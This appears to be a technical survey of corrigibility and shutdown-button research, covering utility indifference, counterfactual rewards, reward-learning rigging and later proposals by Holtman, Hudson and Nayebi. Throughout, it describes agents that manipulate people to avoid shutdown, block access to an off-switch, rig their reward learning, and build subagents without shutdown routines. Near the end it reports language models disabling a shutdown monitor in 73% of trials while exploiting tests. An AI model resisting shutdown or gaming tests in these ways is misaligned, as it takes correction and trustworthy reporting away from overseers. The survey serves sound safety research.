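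In fact the agent always gets 0, the worst possible result by its own utility function. When it shuts down at once, nobody has pressed the button, and when it makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses it. The agent still has no incentive to destroy the button, as Taylor and Olah intended.

In a longer, ten-step version, people press the button after the eighth paperclip unless the agent has destroyed it. One of the stable policies is to stop after 7 paperclips half the time and make all 10 the other half. When the agent makes all 10, it makes the last two after people have told it to stop. Taylor tried other rules that would prevent this, but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would keep the rule after reconsidering it.

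### Letting chance set the button

Arbital describes Olah and Taylor's actual proposal as causal, using Judea Pearl's do() operator for reasoning about interventions. Conditioning on an unpressed button selects the cases in which nobody presses it, whereas do(no press) supposes that something outside holds the button up and leaves everything that happened before unchanged. An asteroid that was going to hit the Earth still hits it, so the agent gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid.

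*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a mechanism that would do this physically. A three-sided die has a tiny chance of triggering a device that holds the button up, and the same chance of triggering one that pushes it down. Otherwise, the button responds normally. The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility function is q · Uₙ in worlds where the device holds the button up, (1 − q) · Uₛ in worlds where the device pushes it down, and 0 in all others. If q is close to 1, this is a form of utility indifference.

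In the coin example, the arm no longer has any value to the agent. In the worlds that count, either the button is blocked and the arm can't press it, or the button goes down whatever the arm does, and the coin lands heads half the time in both cases. If q is 1/2, the agent also prepares for both outcomes, unlike an indifferent agent. The sorting robot would give up 0.5 to calibrate its scanner, because the improvement of 4 under R′ would count for 2. The drawback is that the agent tends to gather resources and put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button goes down.

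But an agent that cares only about these rare worlds treats the button as unconnected to anything people do. Suppose q is 1/2 and a programmer is reaching for the button, so that a press is 99% likely. The agent is offered a bet that wins 2 if the button isn't pressed and loses 1 if it is. It values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accepts, although the true expectation is a loss of 0.97. Readers of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* had noticed the same failure to respond to signs that a press was coming. *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, whose author independently reinvented the causal rule, gives an everyday example in which the button is lying on the floor and the agent doesn't bother to avoid stepping on it.

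The other problem in *Two problems* is more serious. If the button doesn't work, the people who pressed it may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. With q near 1, the agent cares almost entirely about worlds in which the button doesn't work. Suppose it earns 10 if people leave it alone and 2 if they try the button and then resort to bombs, with an even chance of each. It then expects 6. If it can spend 1 on manipulating people so that they never resort to bombs, it expects 9. It could do this by persuading them that nothing is wrong, but then they won't press the button either. The designers could tell everyone not to react when the button fails, but *Two problems* dismisses this as brittle and unrealistic.

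Armstrong's comparison has the same weakness. It makes a press worth as much to the agent as a failed press, which is 2 here, while no press is worth 10. The agent would give up as much as 4 to rule out a press that is 50% likely. The 2015 formula of Soares and colleagues ignores failed presses, so the bombs don't affect it, but it makes the arm attractive again. Designers who use failed presses for comparison would have to make sure that a failure has few consequences, for instance by making blocked signals so rare that nobody plans for them. Even that might not be enough, because people who see a dangerous machine ignore its off-switch will probably react even without a plan.

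*Two problems* attributes both faults to the agent ignoring nearly all the worlds that might be real. Arbital reports a similar suspicion that an agent may assign little or no probability to the actual world if it ignores how the button is really connected to everything else. Neither source offers a version of utility indifference without this defect.

### The argument resumes in 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the 2015 paper's four authors worked, still describes the problem as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025) reposts on LessWrong parts of MIRI's online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, a computer scientist proposes scaling two utility functions so that the agent expects the same utility from both. MIRI replies that the balance lasts only a moment, because every setback makes shutdown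 more attractive. The scientist then has another "clever idea", which MIRI says is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify its user after each setback to provoke a press. MIRI adds that it held workshops on the problem, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

A commenter in the *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* thread came up with a solution within minutes, then learned that it was essentially Armstrong's method with a known fix for the problem of managing the news. In the example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will get £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When the button is pressed, a device calculates how long Bob would take to reach each place from where he is, and adjusts his reward so that he expects the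 same total. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, he gets an extra £10.

This payment passes MIRI's test. Suppose a traffic jam adds 20 minutes to both journeys. The bridge is now 40 minutes away and the cathedral 50, so a press still brings Bob £10. He has lost £20 whether or not anyone presses the button, so he gains nothing by frightening Alice. MIRI's objection is correct for the formula of Soares and colleagues, which would compare Bob's position with all the cases in which his button stayed up, but not for a payment calculated from his actual position. The commenter concluded that the method fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals at any moment without giving the AI a reason to control the button, and wondered why the book presents the problem as open.

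That seems right for a walk through London, because the time to Tower Bridge doesn't depend on how Alice feels about being ignored. For a powerful AI, the designers would have to define "carrying on after a press". If it includes people's attempts to stop the AI by force, a press is worth less to the AI than no press, so the AI has a reason to prevent one. If it leaves those attempts out, the designers must describe a world in which people press an off-switch and don't object when the AI ignores it.

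The commenter's problem is also narrower than MIRI's. MIRI wanted an AI that keeps the switching code when it can edit itself and installs the same button in every robot it builds, whereas Bob would make no effort to keep his receiver working. Others in the thread instead disputed the premise that a highly capable AI has to be an expected-utility maximiser.

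## Rewards that depend on events the agent cannot influence

Every compensatory reward depends on an estimate of what the agent would have received without the change. Designers can avoid this estimate by giving the agent both reward functions from the start and letting an event the agent cannot influence determine which one applies. The agent then gains nothing by trying to make the event more or less likely, so it needs no compensation.

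Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. At the door, it loses 1 whenever it asks for identity papers or is corrected by a human check, which covers a random 1% of guests. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't. Whether the guest has a wristband therefore determines which of two reward functions applies, and the robot can influence this event because it hands out the wristbands.

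Each part of this reward works on its own, but together they lead the robot to give everyone a wristband. Half the guests are adults, and honest sorting, which goes by appearance, is right two times in three. It costs 1/300 per guest in fines, and half the guests end up with a wristband and a drink, so it is worth

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300

or about 0.497. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, the fines rise to 1/200, but 199 guests in 200 keep their wristbands:

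199/200 − 1/200 = 0.99

In general, suppose that R₀ should apply if an event Y occurs and R₁ if it does not. After a complete history h, the agent receives

P(Y | h) · R₀(h) + P(not Y | h) · R₁(h)

The probabilities are 1 and 0 if the history settles whether Y occurred, and otherwise lie in between. If Y is unriggable, meaning that no choice of policy changes its probability, the agent can't shift weight from one function to the other. Having a wristband is riggable, so the designers need a substitute for it.

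### What would have happened under a default policy

One substitute is the policy counterfactual. The designers choose a fixed default policy, π₀, and replace the actual event X with the event Y that X would have happened if the agent had followed π₀ from the start. Its probability is

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀)

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s. The agent's observations tell it which starting state is likely, and the default policy determines how likely X would have been from there. The starting state lies before the agent's first action, so the agent can learn about Y but can't change its probability.

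Armstrong and O'Rourke's default policy is to ask every guest for papers. Under that policy, adults get wristbands and minors don't, so Y means that the guest is an adult. The robot only has to work out what the default policy would have led to. It never has to follow the policy, which would earn it −1 per guest.

The reward for a drink is now the probability that the guest is an adult minus the probability that the guest is a minor. If a guest looks like an adult and still has a wristband at the bar, the probability that they are an adult is 200/299, so a drink is worth about 0.34. Serving a guest who looks like a minor has a negative expected value, unless a human check has shown that the guest is an adult. Handing out extra wristbands therefore adds nothing to the reward from drinks and raises the fines. Honest sorting is worth 50/300 per guest, while giving everyone a wristband is worth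 49/300, so the robot sorts honestly.

The method depends on a suitable default policy. If the default were to give everyone a wristband, Y would hold for all adults and 99% of minors, and the robot would serve minors at the bar. The method also stops people from using the actual event to control the robot. With papers as the default, Y depends only on the guest's age, so if a manager cut the wristband off a drunken adult, the robot would still earn a reward of 1 for serving him.

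### Stand-ins for the actual event

The causal counterfactual is meant to keep that control. Suppose that R₁ should apply if X happens and R₀ if it does not. The designers choose two stand-in events, Y₁ for X and Y₀ for its absence, and give the agent

P(Y₀ | h) · R₀(h) + P(Y₁ | h) · R₁(h)

The stand-ins have to meet four conditions:

1. Both are unriggable.
2. After any history, Y₁ is at most as probable as X would be under the policy that makes X least likely. The same holds for Y₀ and the absence of X.
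3. Y₀ is statistically independent of R₀, and Y₁ of R₁.
4. After any history, at least one of the stand-ins is still possible.

Once X is certain, its absence has probability 0, so Y₀ also has probability 0 by condition 2, and only the term with R₁ remains. By conditions 1 and 3, the expected value of that term is P(Y₁ | h), which the agent can't change, times the expected value of R₁. P(Y₁ | h) is greater than 0 by condition 4, so the agent maximises R₁. If X becomes impossible, the agent maximises R₀ for the same reason. The three-sided die that occasionally holds a button up or forces it down follows the same pattern.

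In the concert example, X is the absence of a wristband, R₀ gives 1 for a drink, and R₁ gives −1. The stand-ins come from the random human check. Y₀ is the event that a human checks an adult, and Y₁ that a human checks a minor. Each happens with one guest in 200. A check always leaves the guest with the right wristband, whatever the robot did at the door, so the checked adults get a drink and the checked minors don't. The robot therefore earns an average of 1/200 per guest from drinks under either policy, and chooses between the policies based on the fines.

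| What the reward for drinks depends on | Wristbands for everyone | Honest sorting |
|---|---|---|
| The actual wristband | 0.99 | 0.497 |
| The wristband under the default policy | 0.163 | 0.167 |
| The human check | 0 | 0.0017 |

The robot again sorts honestly. If a check removes a guest's wristband, Y₀ becomes impossible and the robot refuses to serve that guest. But the stand-ins must cover every way people use the wristband. If managers also removed wristbands from drunk adults, a human might have checked such a guest earlier. Y₀ would then still be possible, condition 2 would fail, and the robot could go on serving him.

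The independence condition is also hard to meet. If humans checked papers only on quiet nights, the robot would run the bar as though every night were quiet, because only those nights would affect its rewards for drinks. Those rewards are also small, because they depend on a rare event. Serving a guest who looks like an adult and has a wristband is worth 2/299, or about 0.007. If pouring a drink carried an effort penalty of 0.01, the robot would serve only the few adults who got a wristband from a human check after the robot had refused them one. The designers could multiply the rewards for drinks by 100, but if they gave them only after an actual check, a robot that learns by trial and error would get feedback on its service from one guest in a hundred. The robot would also take bets that it loses only when nobody checks, as an agent with effective disbelief does.

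### Planning in an edited model

Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives of this kind with causal influence diagrams, which mark the agent's decisions and rewards and use arrows to connect causes to their effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. At the concert, such a chain leads from the decision at the door through the wristband to the reward for drinks. The policy counterfactual breaks this chain by replacing the wristband with the guest's age, which the robot's decision doesn't affect. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one quantity may depend on another.

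Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, breaks the chain in the agent's model of the world without changing the reward function. His agent learns to predict its surroundings from a record of its observations. At each step it builds a model of the future, the "planning world", which the designers deliberately make inaccurate in certain respects. It finds the best action in that model and takes that action in the real world.

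For the concert robot, the designers could delete the arrow from the decision at the door to the wristband at the bar. In the planning world, a coin toss would then decide whether each guest arrives at the bar with a wristband. At the door, the robot would expect 1/2 from drinks whatever it did, so honest sorting would be worth 149/300 (about 0.497), slightly more than the 0.495 for giving everyone a wristband. At the bar, it would build a new planning world that starts from whether the guest in front of it has a wristband, and serve accordingly. A manager could therefore stop the drinks by removing a wristband, and the design would not rely on a rare check.

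In Holtman's example, people can send an agent a new reward function through a terminal. The agent's current function counts paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives a reward of 10 to the power of 10,000. An agent that plans with an accurate model types in the new function. In Holtman's planning world, the function currently on the terminal scores all future steps, so typing in another one earns nothing and the agent makes paperclips. If people send a new function, the agent reads it at the next step and starts planning with it.

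He defines indifference by a substitution. The agent is indifferent to a variable in the planning world if the expected reward stays the same whatever rule the designers put in place of the one that normally sets that variable. To make an agent indifferent to a chosen variable, they go through four steps:

1. They draw a diagram of the real world that includes the agent's record of observations.
2. They draw a planning world that projects the agent's surroundings, with its actions as decisions and with rewards from the intended reward function.
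3. They find every path that leads from a decision through the chosen variable to a reward, and delete or reroute arrows until none is left.
4. They define the agent by the two diagrams together.

The third step always succeeds, since deleting all the rewards would satisfy it. The hard part is cutting the unwanted paths while still getting useful behaviour. Designers must also be able to find the variable in the agent's learned model, which may otherwise be nearly a black box. Holtman handles this by keeping the terminal's signal separate from everything else the agent predicts. The method suits agents that plan with an explicit model. In theory, designers could train an agent without such a model to act the same way, but Holtman warns that the training might take impractically long.

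According to Holtman, the terminal agent behaves exactly like one he built in 2020 with a compensating term in its reward function. The edited model therefore keeps the known drawbacks of indifference, such as the failure to prepare for a change. But designers can see the indifference in the diagram, whereas the earlier design needed dense proofs to show it. The edited model also removes the need for rare events in the real world. Armstrong's oracle, which chooses its answers as if nobody would read them, needs a device that occasionally erases an answer. In Holtman's version, the erasures happen only in the planning world.

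Removing an agent's direct incentive to control its stop button can leave indirect ones. Holtman describes an agent whose planning world omits the button's effect, so it gains nothing directly by keeping the button unpressed. But the planning world still contains people, and the agent might make more paperclips by threatening them until they help. If the threats work better when people can't reach the button, the agent has a reason to block access to it. The people in the planning world may also attack an agent that ignores its terminal, which brings back the problem of the failed button press. Holtman suggests watching for any attempt to block the button and pressing it before the agent succeeds.

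### When the agent learns which reward function is right

The wristband gives the robot information about whom to serve, but the robot can choose what that information will be. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the same fault in agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

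Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is then riggable, because the child picks its career by choosing which parent to ask. It would ask its mother even if doing so lowered its reward by 1 under both reward functions, because it would then get 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking its father would give more reward under either function alone. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it, and that for every riggable process they can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does.

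If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because "banker" has a probability of 1/2 whichever parent the child asks. But an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. The agent does this because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because the probability that the agent will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way. Reversing the reward changes which side the agent plays when a white win is rewarded.

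Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment, μ, fix the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If their answers are independent, it doesn't. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of "banker", and a child who asks the father becomes certain of "doctor", so both answers would have to be correct in the same world.

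The policy counterfactual turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent maximises whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour, so it can write a function and put it in the envelope itself. If the agent instead maximises the function that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing about that function by writing its own.

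They tested this in a small grid, where an agent could fetch money (10 for a banker) or a stethoscope (1 for a doctor) and lost 0.1 per step. The mother stood further away than the father. The counterfactual learner's default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The ordinary learner gave both careers equal weight until it heard an answer, then adopted that answer.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own count | Ordinary learner, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner |
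|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two cases, both learners knew the answers in advance. The ordinary learner walked to the mother to hear "banker", because its reward function would change only if it heard the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it asked nobody and took the money, which still counted for half. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer.

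Even an uninfluenceable process may lead to strange behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same best policies, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The result covers the process that leads the chess player to lose on purpose. The uninfluenceable process may need odd reward functions. In the one they construct for the child with independent parents, the reward in a world where both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

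Designers can also make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction after each action, which applies the idea of compensation to whole reward functions. Suppose the default action leads to the reward function R, while another action lets a fair coin choose between R and R′. After the second action, the correction adds half of R and subtracts half of R′. The agent's reward function is then 1.5R − 0.5R′ if the coin chooses R, and 0.5R + 0.5R′ if it chooses R′. The average of the two is R, the same as under the default action. But when the coin chooses R, the agent gains by doing badly on R′, which is dangerous if R′ measures something people want.

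The policy counterfactual avoids such mixtures but gives people no control while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Keeping some control over a learning agent

Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual approach with direct learning, in which the agent maximises the reward function that the user intends and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. In both designs, the diagram has no path through which the agent could gain from choosing its reward function. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the safe default policy is to go to the user's square and stay there. A counterfactual agent that knows how the user behaves predicts that the user would have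 set the reward to diamonds under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

Both agents still have a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might interrogate the user by force to get it. Both may also ignore a real correction. A direct learner ignores a correction it judges uninformative, and that judgment depends on assumptions about human behaviour that the designers must supply and may get wrong. A counterfactual agent ignores a correction that the user would not have made under the default policy, as with the drunken adult at the bar.

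The diagrams also depend on certain arrows being absent, and designers could easily overlook an influence that should have an arrow. For instance, the counterfactual design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

A reward function can also receive false information. In another of their grids, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera and collect the reward for them. One remedy is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, which it needs for planning, rather than on the latest camera image. The policy counterfactual at the concert already does this, since it rewards drinks according to the probability that the guest is an adult. But the remedy works only if the reward function interprets the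 beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to distort them.

To restore some control, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with indifference. The agent learns its reward function by one of these methods and plans for what it may learn, but it ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a rule that always returns the currently installed reward function, and then correct that function by hand. The agent has no reason to resist the replacement or prepare for it, because its plans treat the current learning process as permanent.

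## Keeping the means of change in working order

An agent that is indifferent to a change has no reason to block it or to keep it possible. People correct a machine through equipment such as a button, a wire or a program that halts other machines, and maintaining this equipment takes time that the agent could spend on its current goal. Under Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible agent should tend to repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and should create new agents only if they are also corrigible. The compensated agent in the same paper has no reason to do any of this.

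### A gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1,000

In one example, an agent is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It can include a routine that safely stops the machines when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing the routine takes slightly longer.

Let vₙ(a) be the utility the agent expects from a first action a by its normal function Uₙ, given that nobody presses the button. Let vₛ(a) be the utility it expects by the shutdown function Uₛ, given that somebody does. Theorem 6 compares two actions, a\* and a#, where a\* is better for ordinary work and a# is better for shutting down:

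ε = vₙ(a\*) − vₙ(a#) > 0

δ = vₛ(a#) − vₛ(a\*) > 0

The compensated agent chooses a\*, however small ε is and however large δ is. Suppose leaving out the routine gains 0.01 under the normal function and loses 1,000 under the shutdown function. The compensation after a press is vₙ(a) − vₛ(a), as before.

| | Writes the routine | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
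| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation after a press | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves the routine out because it gains 0.01 by doing so, whether or not a press comes. The compensation covers the whole loss of 1,000 and adds the 0.01.

Without the compensation, the agent would write the routine if it put the chance of a press above about one in 100,000. But it would also lose at least 10 units if the button were pressed, which gives it a reason to prevent a press. The compensation removes that reason, along with the agent's reason to prepare for a press.

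### Unused buttons, subagents and successors

The result holds for any probability of a press, so it applies both to a button that people use every day and to one they keep for emergencies. If the cable to the button frays, the agent will not give up 0.01 units of utility to repair it, because by Theorem 4 it will not give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It will not give up 0.001 units to send its programmers a message either, so people are most likely to discover that an emergency button is broken when they need it.

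The problem grows with each subagent the agent builds. If leaving the shutdown function out of a control program saves the agent 0.01 units, leaving it out of a hundred programs gains it 1 unit, and all hundred keep running after the button is pressed. The same problem arises when the agent moves to new hardware or rewrites its own code. Even if it kept its compensation through every rewrite, it would not accept the slightest inconvenience to preserve its ability to shut down.

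However, the agent does not prefer unsafe machinery. It would write the stop routine if doing so saved 0.01. Designers could therefore supply software that already includes the routine and takes work to remove it from. This helps only with machinery the designers have foreseen.

Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of utility indifference avoids this failure but still leads to bad gambles. It is hard to see how it could avoid the failure, since it also cancels the value of the new function. The sorting robot that stripped its scanner for a gain of 0.1 behaved as Theorem 6 describes.

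### Two requirements that conflict

Before a press, the compensated agent behaves exactly like a Uₙ-maximiser that is certain no press will come. Such a maximiser would take the extra 0.01 rather than write the stop routine, which it regards as useless. An agent that gave up 0.01 to write the routine would therefore not be purely maximising its current goal. Of the five requirements for the shutdown problem, the fourth is that subagents obey shutdown commands, and the fifth is that the agent maximise Uₙ "otherwise". A perfectly indifferent agent meets the fifth requirement in the strictest sense and so fails the fourth.

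To resolve the conflict, designers have to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up to stay correctable. Soares and colleagues reject the answer "any amount", because an agent might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. For the agent to give up only a finite amount, it must give Uₛ some weight before a press, as it does under the causal rule, in which chance sets the button. If both functions count equally, writing the routine is worth 10 + 0 = 10 and leaving it out is worth 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99, so the agent writes it.

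Somebody must also define Uₛ. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown command arrives when a building is half finished. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days. With compensation, Uₛ has no effect on the agent's choices until the button is pressed, so mistakes in Uₛ don't show up before then.

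### Whether the human asks at the right time

A working button is of little use to someone who does not know that it is time to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out three conditions under which a human benefits from being able to stop an agent:

- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the agent and all its subagents shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information available, carrying on would be worse than stopping.
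- Caution: stopping the agent leaves the human, on average, no worse off than some neutral level, which counts as 0.

Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that a well-informed human would not dare switch it off. Together, the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Stopping is worth at least 0 on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the human asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

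Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference meets a weak version of these conditions, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur. But the proof needs four assumptions. First, maximising the normal reward given no request must leave the human vigilant. Second, it must leave the agent able to obey. Third, both answers from the human must always be possible. Fourth, stopping must be harmless whatever the agent does. Theorem 6 undermines the second assumption, and the first and fourth largely assume that the human is well informed and safe from harm.

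In their counterexample, an AI system can manipulate a human before the human decides whether to request a shutdown. The human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and reports this correctly unless the system interferes. Manipulation raises the system's normal reward, but it sometimes stops the human from requesting a shutdown they want, which lowers their utility by 4. The indifferent system manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it gets. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the system had simply shut down.

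Indifference removes the motive to manipulate people into pressing or not pressing the button, but other motives for manipulation remain. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. An indifferent chatbot would still flatter a user if that made uninterrupted conversations longer, though it would not do so to avoid a request to stop. The flattery might still make the user less likely to ask it to stop.

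The causal rule fails in the same counterexample, although it gives the agent a reason to avoid creating disobedient subagents. Carey and Everitt therefore propose maximising reward subject to all three conditions. This works by definition whenever some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply have the agent maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects.

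### Holtman's safety layer

Koen Holtman kept the compensation in his reply to Soares and colleagues. His 2019 design adds a safety layer to an agent that can reason about preserving its own utility function. He proved that the layer works in a large class of worlds without hostile forces, and that the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of it. He conceded that forces in a hostile world might be strong enough to break the layer. He tested this design in his simulated car factory.

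The agent's incentive to protect the layer is partly the ordinary incentive to preserve a goal. If a stranger rewrites the agent's reward function and no compensation follows, the agent does worse by its current function, so it has a reason to guard against this. That incentive does not extend to all the equipment people might need after the shutdown button is pressed. Carey and Everitt group Holtman's 2020 design with the other indifference methods, whose agents need not preserve equipment that matters only during shutdown.

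Hudson objects that the 2020 design leaves things out of its description of the world. This also matters for upkeep, because an agent whose model contains no signal line cannot plan to repair one. The objection seems less apt for Holtman's 2019 design, which models agents that reason about their own utility functions. These agents shut down on request and, if the compensating reward is exact, have no reason to prevent or cause a button press. That reward also gives them no reason to build safe subagents, so whether they do depends on what their current utility function rewards.

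### Rewarding acceptance as if it were refusal

Hudson's corrigibility transformation lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, instead of compensating it when its reward function changes. Every action therefore has two versions, one that refuses updates and one that accepts them. As before, the agent cares only about its next reward. That reward is the long-run value of the refusing version under the agent's original goal G, plus the small bonus δ if the agent chooses the accepting version.

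Suppose an agent can reach a target worth 20 by walking straight across a tile that has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. It can also detour to a button that disables the tile, but then the target is worth only 16.

| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, refusing updates | 20 | 20 |
| Straight on, accepting updates | 2 | 20 + δ |
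| Button first, refusing updates | 16 | 16 |
| Button first, accepting updates | 16 | 16 + δ |

If the designers forbade refusal, the original agent would compare 2 with 16 and press the button. Allowing refusal removes the reason to press it, and the transformation then makes acceptance the best choice.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every authorised update never changes which actions are best. The transformed goal is corrigible because it values every action as if the agent refused updates, so making updates impossible leaves those values unchanged. Hudson also proves that, until the first request for an update, the agent scores as well on G as an agent that pursues G directly, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. No other corrigible goal scores higher on G when the agent's goal is sure to persist.

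The transformation adds no compensatory reward, but an agent that accepts a shutdown still gets credit for what it would have achieved by refusing. The positive term in Soares and colleagues' formula provides the same credit. The formula's negative term is unnecessary here because the agent gives no weight to rewards under its next goal.

Hudson claims that the basic transformation meets every requirement on the list except the one about subagents. The transformation does not make the agent look after the channel that carries updates, so a robot that gains a motor by cutting its signal line would still cut the line. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect and suggests combining the transformation with methods that favour cautious actions.

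Hudson extends the transformation to subagents by adding a penalty for creating any agent that is not recursively corrigible. The penalty is larger than the gap between the best and worst action values, so no gain can outweigh it. The agent can also refuse updates to its subagents, and its reward is again calculated as if it does. Otherwise it would have a reason to avoid building correctable subagents, since people might redirect them.

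This resolves the conflict behind Theorem 6 by placing safe subagents above all other goals. It need not lead to the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues, because the penalty depends on whether an action belongs to a fixed set, not on how sure the agent is. But someone has to specify the set, which Hudson assumes is known and suggests approximating for now by actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That approximation would not cover hand-written software for a crane, which is close to the example that Theorem 6 comes from.

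The August 2026 version reports three experiments. In a gridworld, two tiles each shut the agent down nine times in ten, and a button could disable each tile. Only one tile counted as an authorised channel, so the agent was supposed to disable the other and then accept any authorised request. With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the 90% expected if they accepted every request. None of the four alternatives exceeded 10%. One of them, which could not refuse requests, disabled the authorised tile in 62.5% of runs.

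In the second gridworld, an agent collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit could trigger an update to its goal. The transformed agents accepted 98% of the updates, compared with 96% for agents that received a large reward for being updated. The transformed agents also stayed slightly closer to the intended behaviour, because the rewarded agents sometimes ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for an update.

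In the third experiment, three language models faced programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were warned that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the prompt told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. They still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases, as intended, since the transformation is meant to preserve the original goal. The experiment shows that the models can follow a description of the goal, but not that training would instil it. None of the three experiments tests the extension to subagents.

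### Ranked components in place of one reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses an impossibility result to argue that no single reward function meets all five requirements across a certain class of environments, if the agent maximises that function's discounted sum. In these environments, the agent can switch itself off, after which it gets 0 reward forever. It can also tamper with its reward, after which every step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Some states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward.

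With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that earns a reward of at most 1 per step from honest work has a discounted return of at most 10. Tampering that earns 2.1 per step from the next step on has a return of 18.9, so the agent has an incentive to tamper. It also has an incentive to keep running in a catastrophic state, because it still earns some reward by carrying on and none by switching off.

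The result applies to fewer agents than it appears to. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, as some of the agents in Everitt and colleagues' work do, gains nothing from a tampered signal. A compensatory reward depends on the agent's expectations as well as on the state and action, so the proposition does not directly rule out compensated agents.

Nayebi's alternative has no compensation. It scores each step by five components, in descending order of weight:

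1. Deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every statement to the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

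The weights differ by enough that no task reward can make up for a violation. Suppose B is 10 and every violation of the low-impact rule lowers the score by at least 0.5 before weighting. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An action that gained 0.01 in the task but made a working switch useless would lose 43. Unlike the compensated agent, this one has a direct reason to leave the switch intact. It also has a reason not to repair a broken switch, because the penalty applies to changes in either direction.

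Nayebi proves that, in the single-step case, the best policy meets every requirement except the one about subagents, which he leaves to the multi-step case. The drawback is that the agent waits for approval whenever it can, so people have to supervise everything it does. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions hold.

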